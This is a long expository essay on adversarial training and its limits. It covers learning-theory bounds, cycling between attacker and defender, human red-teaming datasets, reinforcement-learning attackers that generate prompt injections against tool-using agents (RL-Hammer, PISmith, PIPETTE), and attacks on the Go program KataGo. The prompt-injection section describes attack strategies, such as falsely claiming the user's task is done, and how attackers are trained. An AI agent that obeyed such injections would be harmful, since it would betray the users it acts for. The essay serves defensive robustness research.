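Real attackers, such as projected gradient descent, the usual method for images, can miss a change that fools the network. Montasser and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee for these imperfect attackers. The developer updates the model after each successful attack and releases the first version to survive a set number of attempts in a row. If the dimension is 20 and the required number is 600, there are at most 21 versions, and the process takes no more than about 12,600 attempts. A version that fails on more than 1% of attempts has less than a 0.25% chance of surviving all 600, so the chance of releasing such a version is at most about 5%.

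This guarantee covers only the attacker used in training, and only if that attacker doesn't learn or change its methods. Montasser and colleagues warn that a stronger attacker might succeed far more often. The gap between Gemini 2.5's results against replayed attacks and against a restarted search is therefore consistent with the guarantee.

Developers can limit how often any attacker succeeds, even one who adapts, if they keep updating the model after release. They have to learn of each successful attack and the correct answer, and the number of successes then can't exceed the Littlestone dimension. Montasser and colleagues consider this realistic for some models that run in the cloud, where a developer can replace the model quickly. Users still suffer the effects of every attack that succeeds in the meantime.

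### When no rule is perfect

All of these limits assume that the model can reach a perfect rule, and nobody has found one even for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Ben-David and colleagues explain that without a perfect rule, the number of errors has no finite limit. The learner can only limit its regret, the number of errors it makes beyond those of the best available rule.

For N rules and T inputs, a learner that randomizes its answers can keep its expected regret to at most √(½ T ln N) if the adversary fixes each correct answer before seeing the learner's. With 1,048,576 rules and 10,000 inputs, this bound is about 263 errors, so if the best rule makes 500 errors, the learner should expect at most 763. Over a million inputs, the bound is about 2,630 errors, or 0.26% of inputs. The learner's failure rate therefore approaches that of the best rule, but if the best rule fails on 5% of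 inputs, more rounds aren't guaranteed to bring the learner's rate below 5%.

The guarantee is looser for a learner who has to call an attacker. Montasser and colleagues' simplest method for this case limits the failure rate to twice that of the best rule, plus a small allowance. If the best rule fails 5% of the time, the limit is a little over 10%. Another of their methods removes the factor of two, but the number of calls it may need grows exponentially with the number of training examples.

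Ordinary training also lacks halving's guarantee against repeating errors. Halving keeps only the rules that agree with all the earlier verdicts, whereas a neural network trained on new attacks can become vulnerable to an old one again. Developers can detect this by retesting the model against every earlier attack, but if each repair can undo another, the repairs may never end.

### Chasing the latest opponent

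Rock-paper-scissors shows how such a process can run forever without progress. Suppose the attacker plays rock, and each side in turn learns the best reply to the other's latest move. The defender learns paper, the attacker scissors, and the defender rock. Three more replies bring the attacker back to rock. Each update beats the move it responds to, but the defender is as easy to beat after a thousand updates as after one.

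Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that adversarial training can fail to settle for the same reason. They studied a linear classifier with many weak features, as in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. When a feature has a positive weight, the attacker shifts its mean from 0.03 to −0.03. A classifier trained on these inputs gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the mean the other way, to 0.09, and the next classifier makes the weight positive again.

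Under certain conditions, including having enough weak features, the weights never converge, although a stable solution exists. That solution is robust because it ignores the weak features. Balcan and colleagues found that training reaches a robust classifier if the objective includes the attacker's best reply, so that the learner accounts for how the attack will change with the weights.

In the proof, the classifier adapts completely to the latest attack before the attacker moves again. Mądry and colleagues changed the weights slightly after each batch, so the theorem does not show that their networks must cycle. The theorem applies more directly to developers who train for a long time on one fixed collection of attacks, discard it and then collect another.

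Keeping past opponents solves the problem in finite zero-sum games, where the number of strategies is limited and one side's gain is the other's loss. In fictitious play, which goes back to papers by Brown and Robinson in 1951, each player chooses the best reply to all of the opponent's past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, if both players begin with rock and repeat their last move whenever two moves are equally good, they then play paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times and so on. The proportions gradually approach one third each.

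After 19 games the record is 10 rocks, 3 papers and 6 scissors. A player who chose moves at random in those proportions would lose an average of 0.21 points per game to an opponent who always played paper. After about 15,000 games, any opponent would gain less than 0.01 points per game on average against the updated mixture. Each player's latest move is still as easy to beat as ever, so a developer who relied on this result would have to deploy a random mixture of past models, or train a single model that performs as well as the mixture.

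The double oracle method (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) keeps a list of strategies for each player. Each round, it works out the best mixture for each side using only the strategies on the lists, finds each side's best reply to the other's mixture from all possible strategies, and adds those replies to the lists. In rock-paper-scissors, if both lists begin with only rock, the method adds paper and then scissors. It then finds the equal mixture and stops, because no reply does better. Zhang and Sandholm explain in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) that the method always finishes, because every round before the last adds a new strategy to at least one list and there are only finitely many strategies.

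Reaching the best play this way may take a very long time. Zhang and Sandholm describe a game in which two players each pick a number and the higher one wins a point, or two points if it is higher by exactly one. The best play is to pick the highest number allowed. But if the players' lists of numbers only go up to 7 so far, the best reply is 8, and the best reply to 8 is 9. When the numbers are written with 20 binary digits, the method typically needs on the order of a million steps from a random start. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in the game of Go, which in this game would be a tiny fraction of the steps needed.

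These are worst cases. Zhang and Sandholm report that tens or hundreds of steps usually suffice in practice, even in very large games, and *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2020) found double oracle faster than fictitious play on several examples. Both methods require each side to find a true best reply. In self-play between language models, the attacker finds only the best reply its training can discover, so its failure to find a better one doesn't prove that the two sides have reached equilibrium.

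### Faults that testers rarely find

Developers often stop testing when new faults become rare. For example, a system might have 100 faults, of which 60 are common and 40 are rare. In each round, testers have a 0.3 chance of finding each common fault and a 0.01 chance of finding each rare one, and they repair whatever they find. The expected results are as follows.

| Round | Faults found in the round | Common faults left | Rare faults left |
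|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.4 | 42.0 | 39.6 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 10.1 | 38.0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 36.2 |

After ten rounds, the number of faults found per round has fallen by 94%, but the number remaining has fallen by only 62%, to about 38. A round can therefore find few new faults even when many remain. Continuing the same tests would reduce the number only slowly, since about 15 of the rare faults would remain even after 100 rounds.

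Software engineers estimate the number of remaining faults from records of this kind using reliability growth models, which *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) describes as curves fitted to the cumulative number of faults found over time. In the Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972, one of the earliest, every fault is equally likely to cause a failure and every repair is immediate and perfect, according to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013). The rate at which new faults are found is therefore proportional to the number left. Fitting this model to the first and tenth rounds of the example gives an estimate of about 65 faults at the start and 3 remaining. The estimate misses nearly all of the rare faults because they have hardly affected the record.

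Later models relax both assumptions. The 2022 paper describes "infinite" models, in which repairs can introduce new faults and the software never becomes free of them. *RESID* (2011) allows code to remain faulty, with a reduced probability, after several repair attempts. Both resemble neural networks more closely, since training on one attack can leave part of the weakness in place or create a new one.

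Some models also include the number of inputs that trigger each fault, called its size. *Size biased Multinomial Modelling of detection data in Software testing* (2024) argues that the total size of the remaining faults measures reliability better than their number. *Estimating Software Reliability Using Size-biased Modelling* (2022) defines reliability as the probability that this total is below a small limit.

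This is sensible for ordinary use. If users run into faults as often as the testers do, the 38 remaining faults will cause only about 5% as many failures as the original 100. But an attacker needs only one fault and doesn't have to search the way the testers did. If a new attacker uses a method suited to the rare faults and has a 0.3 chance of finding each of the 36 that remain, they can expect to find about 11 in the first round.

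## How the choice of hard cases shapes what is learned

The rare faults in that example survive because the testers search the same way every round. Training has a similar limit, since a model can learn only from the hard cases its developers obtain. They can pay people to fool the model, pick out examples in existing data that it gets wrong, or train another model to attack it. Each method finds some kinds of failure much more readily than others, which affects what the model learns to resist.

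### Three rounds with human attackers

Before language models could write good attacks, researchers recruited people through crowdsourcing websites to write them. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, asked workers to write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe. The classifier had learned from about 115,000 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. After each round of 1,000 successful messages, the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. From the second round on, a message counted only if it got past both the original classifier and the newest one.

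The workers' average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The later rounds also required messages to get past the original classifier, but this explains little of the fall, because fewer than 1% of messages got past the newest classifier but not the original. When other workers wrote offensive messages with no classifier to beat, 18.2% of the messages contained a word from a standard list of obscenities, compared with 2.6%, 1.5% and 1.2% in the three adversarial rounds. Workers in the adversarial rounds relied more on negation, figures of speech and remarks that offend only a reader with some knowledge of the world.

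Dinan and colleagues compared classifiers by F1 score, which is high only when a classifier catches most offensive messages and raises few false alarms. On test messages from the three adversarial rounds, the final adversarially trained classifier scored 67.6, while one trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages scored 41.8. On ordinary messages, the adversarially trained classifier scored 83.7, lower than the other's 88.0. The third round had reduced its score on these messages from 85.3. Its score on the original Wikipedia comments fell from 83.3 to 78.0 over all three rounds.

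The team then showed workers part of a conversation and asked them to write the next line. Context can make a harmless message cruel, such as a cheerful "yes" to someone who asks whether to hurt themselves. Against the classifier trained on all three rounds of single messages, the workers' average score went back up to 2.89, higher than in the second round. The earlier training had given limited protection against attackers who could use the context.

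In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran three much larger rounds on natural language inference, where a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Workers received a passage and one of these answers, and tried to write a statement for which that answer was right but the model chose another. Other people then checked the statements that had fooled the model. The share of all statements that fooled it and passed the check fell from 18.3% in the first round to 8.1% in the second. It was 6.9% in the third, counting only passages from Wikipedia, the source used in the earlier rounds.

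A selection effect makes the test scores harder to interpret. RoBERTa, a language model, was the target in the last two rounds. After training on the first two rounds, it scored 20.4% on the third-round test, below the 33% that guessing would give. A low score was to be expected, because the test consists of statements that models of this kind had misclassified.

BERT, an older model, provides a fairer comparison because it was not the target in the third round. It scored 28.8% on the third-round test with no adversarial training, 33.4% after training on the first two rounds, and 46.1% after the third-round examples were added. Most of the improvement therefore came from the third-round examples, although there were also more of them than in the first two rounds combined. Unlike the classifier for offensive messages, the models kept almost all of their accuracy on two older benchmarks.

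### One round compared with twenty

A fair test of human attackers compares their examples with ordinary ones written by people from the same pool. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups, all writing questions about the same 10,000 short Wikipedia passages. One group earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model BERT, another earned a bonus for each question that fooled the model ELECTRA, and the third saw no model. The team then trained models on equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary questions.

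Training on adversarial questions helped models answer other adversarial questions. On a test that earlier researchers had built by having people write questions to fool RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT answered 21.9% of questions exactly, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. But on nine of 12 other datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions, and on six the difference was more than ten percentage points. On biomedical questions, for example, it answered 35.1% exactly after ordinary training and 23.5% after training on the questions that had fooled it. An exception was DROP, a test of reasoning about numbers whose questions were also written against a model.

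The workers' choice of questions helps to explain this. BERT was probably good at finding dates and names, so workers who wanted the bonus learned to ask about other things. Among the held-out questions, 148 in the ordinary set began with "when", compared with 50 in the adversarial set, whose questions had fooled BERT. For "who", the counts were 220 and 159. A model trained on the adversarial set gets less practice with simple questions, which make up much of what ordinary users ask.

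Kaushik and colleagues studied a single round with fixed models. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied many rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. To make this affordable, they returned to natural language inference and used only ten passages, taken from old books of science, history, biography and fiction. The model had to decide only whether a statement definitely followed from the passage.

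The experiment had three conditions, with separate workers in each. In the first, the workers saw no model. In the second, they earned a bonus for fooling a model that stayed fixed for all 20 rounds. In the third, the team updated the model after every round, about once a day, using all the statements collected so far. Each condition produced 550 statements a round, or 11,000 over the 20 rounds. At least three other workers then labelled each statement without seeing its author's answer, and the team discarded statements on which the workers disagreed too much.

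Eight researchers wrote 1,000 test statements about the same ten passages, without a model to attack. For the first four rounds, ordinary training data gave the best results on this test. Its benefit then levelled off, while adversarial data continued to help. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements written against the updated model was right 84.4% of the time. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the ordinary model was right about 79% of the time. The model trained on statements written against the fixed model scored in between, and all three differences were statistically significant. People averaged 93.2%.

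| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements kept after label checks | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Distinct pairs of neighbouring words | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Accuracy without reading the passage | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Accuracy of a newer model trained on the statements | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

The adversarial statements were longer and more varied, even when the team compared equal numbers from each condition. They also contained fewer accidental clues. A model that never read the passage could guess 75.4% of the answers to ordinary statements from the wording alone, but only about 70% of the answers to adversarial ones. In the updated-model condition, workers had to think of new kinds of statements as the model learned to handle the old ones, and the grammar of the statements grew more complex from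 round to round. In the other two conditions, it stayed about the same.

This may also explain why the advantage took several rounds to appear. A small set of unusual statements leaves many ordinary ones uncovered, and a model may need many examples before it learns anything general. Adversarial statements cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, so 10 adversarial rounds cost roughly as much as 20 ordinary rounds. But the benefit of ordinary data had already levelled off, so spending the difference on more of it would probably not have closed the gap.

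The improvement did not extend beyond the ten passages. On two outside datasets, the final models from all three conditions performed about as well as the starting model. By the end, each passage had around 700 training statements. Wallace and colleagues showed that repeated rounds can cover a small subject better than ordinary data, even on questions that weren't written to fool a model. But developers of an email assistant can't collect 700 attacks for every email it will read.

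### Wrong labels among the hard cases

A search for a model's mistakes also turns up mistakes by the people who labelled the data. In *Adversarial NLI*, 18.5% of the workers' statements appeared to fool the model, but other people confirmed only about half of these cases. An unconfirmed statement might be ambiguous, or the worker might have been wrong and the model right.

The same problem arises in hard-example mining, which runs a model over existing data and trains it further on the examples it gets most badly wrong. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 20 of them labeled incorrectly. A model that gives the true answer 95% of the time will disagree with about 49 of the 980 correct labels and 19 of the 20 incorrect ones. Bad labels make up 2% of the dataset but 28% of the apparent mistakes. If the model improves to 99%, it will disagree with about 10 correct labels and 20 incorrect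 ones, so two-thirds of the apparent mistakes will be bad labels. As the model improves, further training on its apparent mistakes therefore becomes less useful unless someone checks them.

Nie and colleagues found a similar pattern. Other people confirmed 62% of the apparent model errors in the first round, 49% in the second, and 47% for Wikipedia passages in the third. Harder statements are also harder for people to judge, which may account for some of the fall. The team then trained models on either confirmed or unconfirmed examples, in equal amounts. The confirmed ones were much more useful, and in the later rounds models trained on the unconfirmed ones did no better than chance.

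AdaBoost, a method that Freund and Schapire developed in the 1990s, puts increasing weight on mistakes. It trains a series of simple classifiers and combines them in a weighted vote. All examples start with equal weight. Let e be the share of the total weight on examples that the latest classifier gets wrong. AdaBoost then multiplies

- the weight of each misclassified example by 1/(2e), and
- the weight of each correctly classified example by 1/(2(1 − e)).

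If e is 0.3, these factors are 1.67 and 0.71. The misclassified examples now carry half the total weight, so the classifier just trained would be right only half the time on the reweighted data, and the next one has to learn something new. AdaBoost also keeps every earlier classifier in the vote, so correcting the latest mistakes doesn't make it cycle as the rock-paper-scissors players did.

Each mistake raises an example's weight by a factor of 7/3 relative to an example classified correctly. After five mistakes in a row, the ratio is (7/3)⁵, or about 69. The extra weight is useful if the example is difficult but correctly labelled. If the label is wrong, a sensible classifier will keep disagreeing with it, and the example's weight will keep growing. If 2% of the examples have wrong labels and the first five classifiers all disagree with those labels, these examples will carry 2% × (1/0.6)⁵,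 or about 26%, of the total weight.

AdaBoost's mathematical guarantee makes no exception for bad labels. If every classifier has a weighted error of at most 0.3, the share of training examples that the final vote gets wrong after T classifiers is at most

(2√(0.3 × 0.7))ᵀ ≈ 0.917ᵀ.

After 80 classifiers this limit is below one in a thousand, so on a dataset of 1,000 examples the vote must match every label, including the wrong ones. If many labels are wrong, the simple classifiers may fail to keep their weighted error that low, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

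In adversarial filtering, developers use a model to find the hardest part of an existing dataset and train only on that. Kaushik and colleagues came close to testing this approach. Their workers wrote questions intended to fool a model. The researchers then built one training set from the questions that had succeeded and another of the same size from a random sample of all the questions. Models trained on the random set usually performed better. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, BERT gave exact answers to 24.7% of questions after training on the random set, 16.1% after training on the successful questions, and 28.6% after training on ordinary questions.

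Questions written to fool a model therefore seem to be useful even when they don't fool it, and discarding those questions made the training data worse. Wrong labels may be part of the reason, because the team had other workers check only about a fifth of the questions. The questions that did fool the model also contained fewer of the common question types, which would also make the training data worse.

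### Automated attackers that repeat themselves

In tests of prompt injection, a program can often check whether an agent, a model that acts through tools such as email, has carried out the attacker's task. Wrong labels are then less of a problem, and developers can collect thousands of attacks without paying people to write them. They usually train a language model as the attacker, by reinforcement learning. In one common version, the attacker writes a group of injections for the same task. Each one earns a reward r of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The training program then computes

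A = (r − μ) / σ,

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Injections with a positive A become more likely in future, and those with a negative A become less likely. If two out of eight succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure.

A success counts the same in this formula whether or not it is new. If both successful injections claimed that the user's request was already finished, the attacker will make that claim more often on the next task, where it may well succeed again. Another approach might work equally well, but the attacker will seldom try it and so will seldom earn a reward for it. This can lead to mode collapse, in which an attack generator keeps repeating a few strategies that already work.

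*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether mode collapse makes attacks less useful as training data. It compared two published attackers, RL-Hammer (2025) and PISmith (2026), which both aim for a high attack success rate. *PISmith* presents its attacker as a tool for testing defences, with changes that help it learn even when a strong defence makes rewards rare. *PIPETTE* instead used the attacker to generate examples for training the defence.

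The team ran each attacker for 250 steps on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task, targeting two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B. They put every injection that worked into a training set. They then trained each target either by having it imitate its own actions on clean inputs or by reinforcement learning that rewarded it only for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

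PISmith was a better attacker than RL-Hammer. It broke Qwen3-4B at least once on 68.75% of the training pairs, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer, and collected 7,132 successful injections, compared with 4,282. On Llama-8B the rates were much closer, at 27.32% and 25.18%.

He and colleagues tested the trained agents on 40 pairs of tasks from another benchmark, with three attacks that were absent from training. One used injections written in advance, and the other two rewrote their injections over about 250 attempts per pair. The table gives the highest of the three attack success rates, then the share of 97 ordinary tasks that the agent completed when not under attack. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of the ordinary tasks and Llama-8B completed 40.2%. The last column is for PIPETTE-Red, an attacker that the team designed to use more varied strategies.

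| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% / 54.6% | 47.5% / 60.8% | 20.0% / 59.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% / 49.5% | 12.5% / 53.6% | 2.5% / 58.8% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% / 29.9% | 27.5% / 25.8% | 10.0% / 35.1% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% / 15.5% | 20.0% / 16.5% | 5.0% / 29.9% |

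In every setting except Qwen3-4B with imitation, the agent trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to break than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. But three of the four differences are only one or two of the 40 test pairs, and each pair accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The fourth, for Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, is eight pairs. If the two sets of results were independent samples, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

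The team also chose the 40 pairs from tasks on which simpler attacks had already broken the undefended Qwen3-4B. This makes them a demanding test for that model, but the rates don't estimate how often attacks would succeed on tasks in general.

These results are fairly good evidence that a stronger attacker doesn't always provide better training data, and weaker evidence that it provides worse data. An attacker used for training has to expose many different weaknesses, while a single working method is enough for testing.

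### What hardened agents lose

Some of the trained agents became much less useful. Llama-8B completed 39 of the 97 ordinary tasks before imitation training on attacks from RL-Hammer or PISmith, and only 15 or 16 afterward. Its worst-case attack success rates of 15% and 20% are therefore not very impressive.

This also complicates the most striking comparison in the table. After reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks, Qwen3-4B was harder to break than after training on PISmith's, but it also completed six fewer ordinary tasks. Some of its extra robustness may come from acting less often. But when Llama-8B was trained with reinforcement learning, the agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks did slightly better on both measures, though its lead on attacks was only one test pair.

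An agent trained by imitation may learn to stop whenever a document contains something phrased as a command, probably because it practises copying correct actions but gets no feedback when it departs from them. Reinforcement learning gives feedback on the agent's own behaviour, but only as a single score at the end. An agent that ignores the injection but gives up halfway through the user's task scores 0, the same as one that carries out the attacker's task, so the score doesn't show which step went wrong.

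Llama-8B may have gained little protection in return. Before any training, the two attacks that rewrite their injections succeeded on 7.5% and 17.5% of the 40 pairs. After reinforcement learning, the worst-case attack success rate was 25% or more, which is not clearly an improvement. However, that figure also includes the injections written in advance, which succeeded against the undefended model on 30% of a larger set of 420 pairs.

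### Rewarding new strategies

RL-Hammer and PISmith both try to reduce repetition, but only by varying the wording. PISmith encourages the attacker to vary its choice of words, and does so less once attacks begin to succeed. RL-Hammer tested a reward for differences between texts and found that the attacker could earn it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences, without changing the underlying trick.

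He and colleagues tried to measure the tricks themselves. A language model first describes how each successful injection redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. The team turns each description into a list of numbers, x, so that similar descriptions have similar lists. It then looks for 32 basic strategies, D, from which it can approximately rebuild all the descriptions, using only a few strategies for each. The calculation minimizes

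½ ‖X − DΓ‖² + α ‖Γ‖₁.

X contains all the descriptions, and Γ records how much of each strategy goes into each description. The first term measures the error in rebuilding the descriptions. The second penalizes using many strategies at once, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

For a new injection, the method finds the closest combination of known strategies, and another language model rates from 0 to 1 how fully those strategies explain the way the injection works. This explainability score should be near 1 for an old trick in new words and near 0 for a new trick.

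The team used this score to check whether the attackers' collections were getting broader. Every 25 steps, it built a set of strategies from all the successful injections so far and measured how well they explained attacks from a separate source. If an attacker kept discovering new strategies, its score should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's score stopped rising, or drifted down, after the first two measurements.

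PIPETTE-Red uses the same score to reward novelty. On top of the usual reward for success, an injection earns

success × (1 − explainability score).

A successful injection with a score of 0.2 earns an extra 0.8, one with a score of 1 earns nothing extra, and a failed injection earns nothing, however original it is. The team rebuilds the list of strategies every 25 steps and keeps the old ones on it, so the attacker can't earn the bonus again by reusing an earlier trick. OpenAI's GPT-Red trains its attacker against several defenders at once, which may also reduce the reward for relying on a single trick.

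With PIPETTE-Red, the explainability score on the separate attacks rose to about 0.60 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 for Llama-8B. Training on its attacks also produced the most robust agent in all four settings. For Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, the worst-case attack success rate was 20.0%, compared with 47.5% after training on PISmith's attacks. The agent completed only one fewer ordinary task, so the improvement is unlikely to come from a general reluctance to act.

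The variety of strategies is a plausible explanation but not the only one. PIPETTE-Red worked on 12 task pairs per step, while RL-Hammer and PISmith worked on four. Over 250 steps, it visited each of the 560 pairs about 5.4 times on average, and the others about 1.8 times. Its training set also contained more successful injections, and their number or the wider range of tasks may account for some of the benefit. Nobody has yet checked the language model's ratings against human judgements, and He and colleagues do not claim that narrow coverage alone caused the weaker defences.

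The second half of the system, PIPETTE-Blue, changes how the agent trains. Before each action, the agent checks whether the latest document contains any instructions and whether its planned action serves the user's request. A further reward applies to each token, the short piece of text that a language model produces at each step. The training program compares the token's probability under two added notes, one telling the agent to ignore the injection and the other telling it to obey. The reward depends on

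log [ probability when told to ignore / probability when told to obey ].

If a token has a probability of 0.6 under the first note and 0.2 under the second, the value is log 3, or about 1.1, so training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the value is −1.1 and training makes it less likely. The agent therefore learns which parts of its response served the user and which served the attacker, rather than having to infer this from one score at the end. The notes exist only during training.

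With this method, Qwen3-4B completed 64.9% of the ordinary tasks and Llama-8B completed 41.2%, both slightly more than before any adversarial training. In a separate test on Qwen3-4B with injections written in advance, the varied attacks and the simple reward for finishing the task safely provided most of the protection, cutting the attack success rate from 46.2% to 3.6%. The checks and the reward for each token lowered it further, to 1.4%. They had a larger effect on usefulness under attack, raising the share of user tasks completed despite an injection from 45.5% to 58.1%.

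The complete system also worked on larger models. On Qwen3.6-27B, the stronger of the two attacks that rewrite their injections succeeded on 70% of the 40 pairs with no defence, 30% with an earlier trained defence called SecOPD, and 5% with PIPETTE. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the attack's success rate fell from 92.5% to 10%. However, the share of user tasks that Qwen3.6-27B completed under attack also fell, from 97.5% to 90%.

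These attacks responded to the agent's behaviour, but they used a small language model with standard instructions that contained nothing about PIPETTE. A new attacker with more resources and knowledge of the defence could do considerably better, as with the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

He and colleagues attacked the original agent, trained it once and stopped. A single pass can't reveal any weaknesses that the training created. A second round may be hard to start, because an attacker trained on the original agent would rarely succeed against the new one. If all eight injections in a group fail, every reward equals the average, so the advantage A is zero for all of them and the attacker learns nothing.

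## Nine rounds of attack and defence in the game of Go

In board games, researchers can start a new round even when the attacker can't yet beat the defender. They make the defending program look ahead less, wait until the attacker wins some games, and then restore the defender's strength in steps. Tseng and colleagues used this method in 2024 to run nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, on a program far stronger than any human player.

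In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it.

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because robustness ought to be easier to achieve there than almost anywhere else. The best programs beat all humans in ordinary play. An attacker can only pass or place a stone on one of at most 361 points, whereas the author of a planted email can write anything. Go is also always played against an opponent, so playing well and resisting attack should require the same skills. The rules don't force a trade-off between the two like the one in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task.

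The experiments used KataGo, then the strongest open-source Go program. Given a position, its neural network predicts likely next moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. KataGo uses these predictions to search ahead. On each "visit", it follows a promising line of play to a new position, evaluates that position with the network, and updates its estimates for the moves that led there. With only 64 visits per move, the December 2023 version had an estimated rating higher than any human has reached.

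KataGo trained through the simplest kind of self-play, in which one program plays both sides. Its network learned to predict the winner and the moves that the search ranked highest. This already resembles adversarial training, since the opponent is always as strong as the player and should punish any mistake that is easy to find.

### The cyclic attack

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023; first released in 2022) tested that expectation. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and KataGo stayed fixed while the attacker trained. The attacker was a smaller network that started from random weights and played repeatedly against KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

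A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first attacker won by getting KataGo, which was playing without search, to pass while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained the attacker again. The rule stopped the first attack, but the retrained attacker exploited a more serious weakness.

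In this second method, the cyclic attack, the attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside. Even an amateur can see that KataGo could save its stones by capturing the small group in the middle. But the network rates the ring as safe, so KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late, and loses the whole ring.

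The cyclic attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 72% when KataGo used ten million. The attacker otherwise plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs whom KataGo beats, so it must be exploiting a particular weakness. Human experts have learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without computer help.

### Training on seeded positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting some of its self-play games from positions containing such rings, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped working. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the research team's website, the May 2023 version of KataGo beat it in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against this version, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

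Tseng and colleagues attacked the December 2023 version of KataGo, which had a full year of this training. After more training, a cyclic attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. To encourage a different strategy, the team started another attacker from an early version of the original that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. This attacker, trained with 6% as much computation as KataGo, found the "gift attack" and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

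*Beyond the Board* (2024), the team's plain-language account, describes how the gift attack works. KataGo needlessly plays a move that lets the attacker capture two of its stones. It then tries to take a stone back, but the rules forbid this because it would recreate an earlier board position. The attacker uses the extra turn to rescue a group that had seemed lost. The mistake is strange because KataGo trained under this rule and its network receives a list of the moves it forbids.

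In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker, which had won 91% of games at 512 visits, won none of 200. Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic attacker, which got KataGo to form a larger, oblong ring. This attacker beat the May version in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

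The repairs probably did not cause these weaknesses. The attacker with the oblong ring also won 35% of games against the December version at 65,536 visits, and Wu found that older networks misjudged the gift positions too. Training on seeded positions quickly removed the faults it covered, with little compute, but left similar ones in place.

### The nine rounds

KataGo's developer mainly wanted a strong player and devoted only a small fraction of training to attacks. Tseng and colleagues devoted much more because they wanted a robust player. They started with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker, and each round had two steps.

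1. They trained the defender further, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They stopped when its win rate levelled off.
2. They froze the defender and trained the attacker further against it. The attacker usually began against a defender with only a few visits per move, and the number doubled whenever the attacker was winning often enough.

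About 10% of the defender's training data came from games against the attacker, because it learned only from its own moves in those games but from both sides' moves in self-play. In trial runs, a share of at least 20% often weakened the defender's ordinary play, and a share of 5% or less slowed its progress against the attack.

The gradual increase in visits mattered a great deal. In the fourth round, the attacker first faced the new defender at 64 visits, won about 3% of games and showed no sign of improving. It made better progress when the team restarted it against a defender at four visits.

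Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest attacker at 256 visits, but it rarely reached 100%, even though the attacker was a weak player. The defenders could also still beat earlier attackers, so they avoided endless cycling. Tseng and colleagues think this was partly luck, because the pool of recent games used for training happened to be large enough to include every earlier round.

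Attackers too could generally beat every earlier defender, although they did not keep their old games for long. A reader of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, the team's account of the first attacks, had compared repairing weaknesses to squeezing a balloon, where pressure in one place produces a bulge in another. If each repair had created the next weakness, the next attack should have failed against defenders from before the repair. It usually succeeded, so the nine rounds look more like the gradual discovery of weaknesses that had existed from the start.

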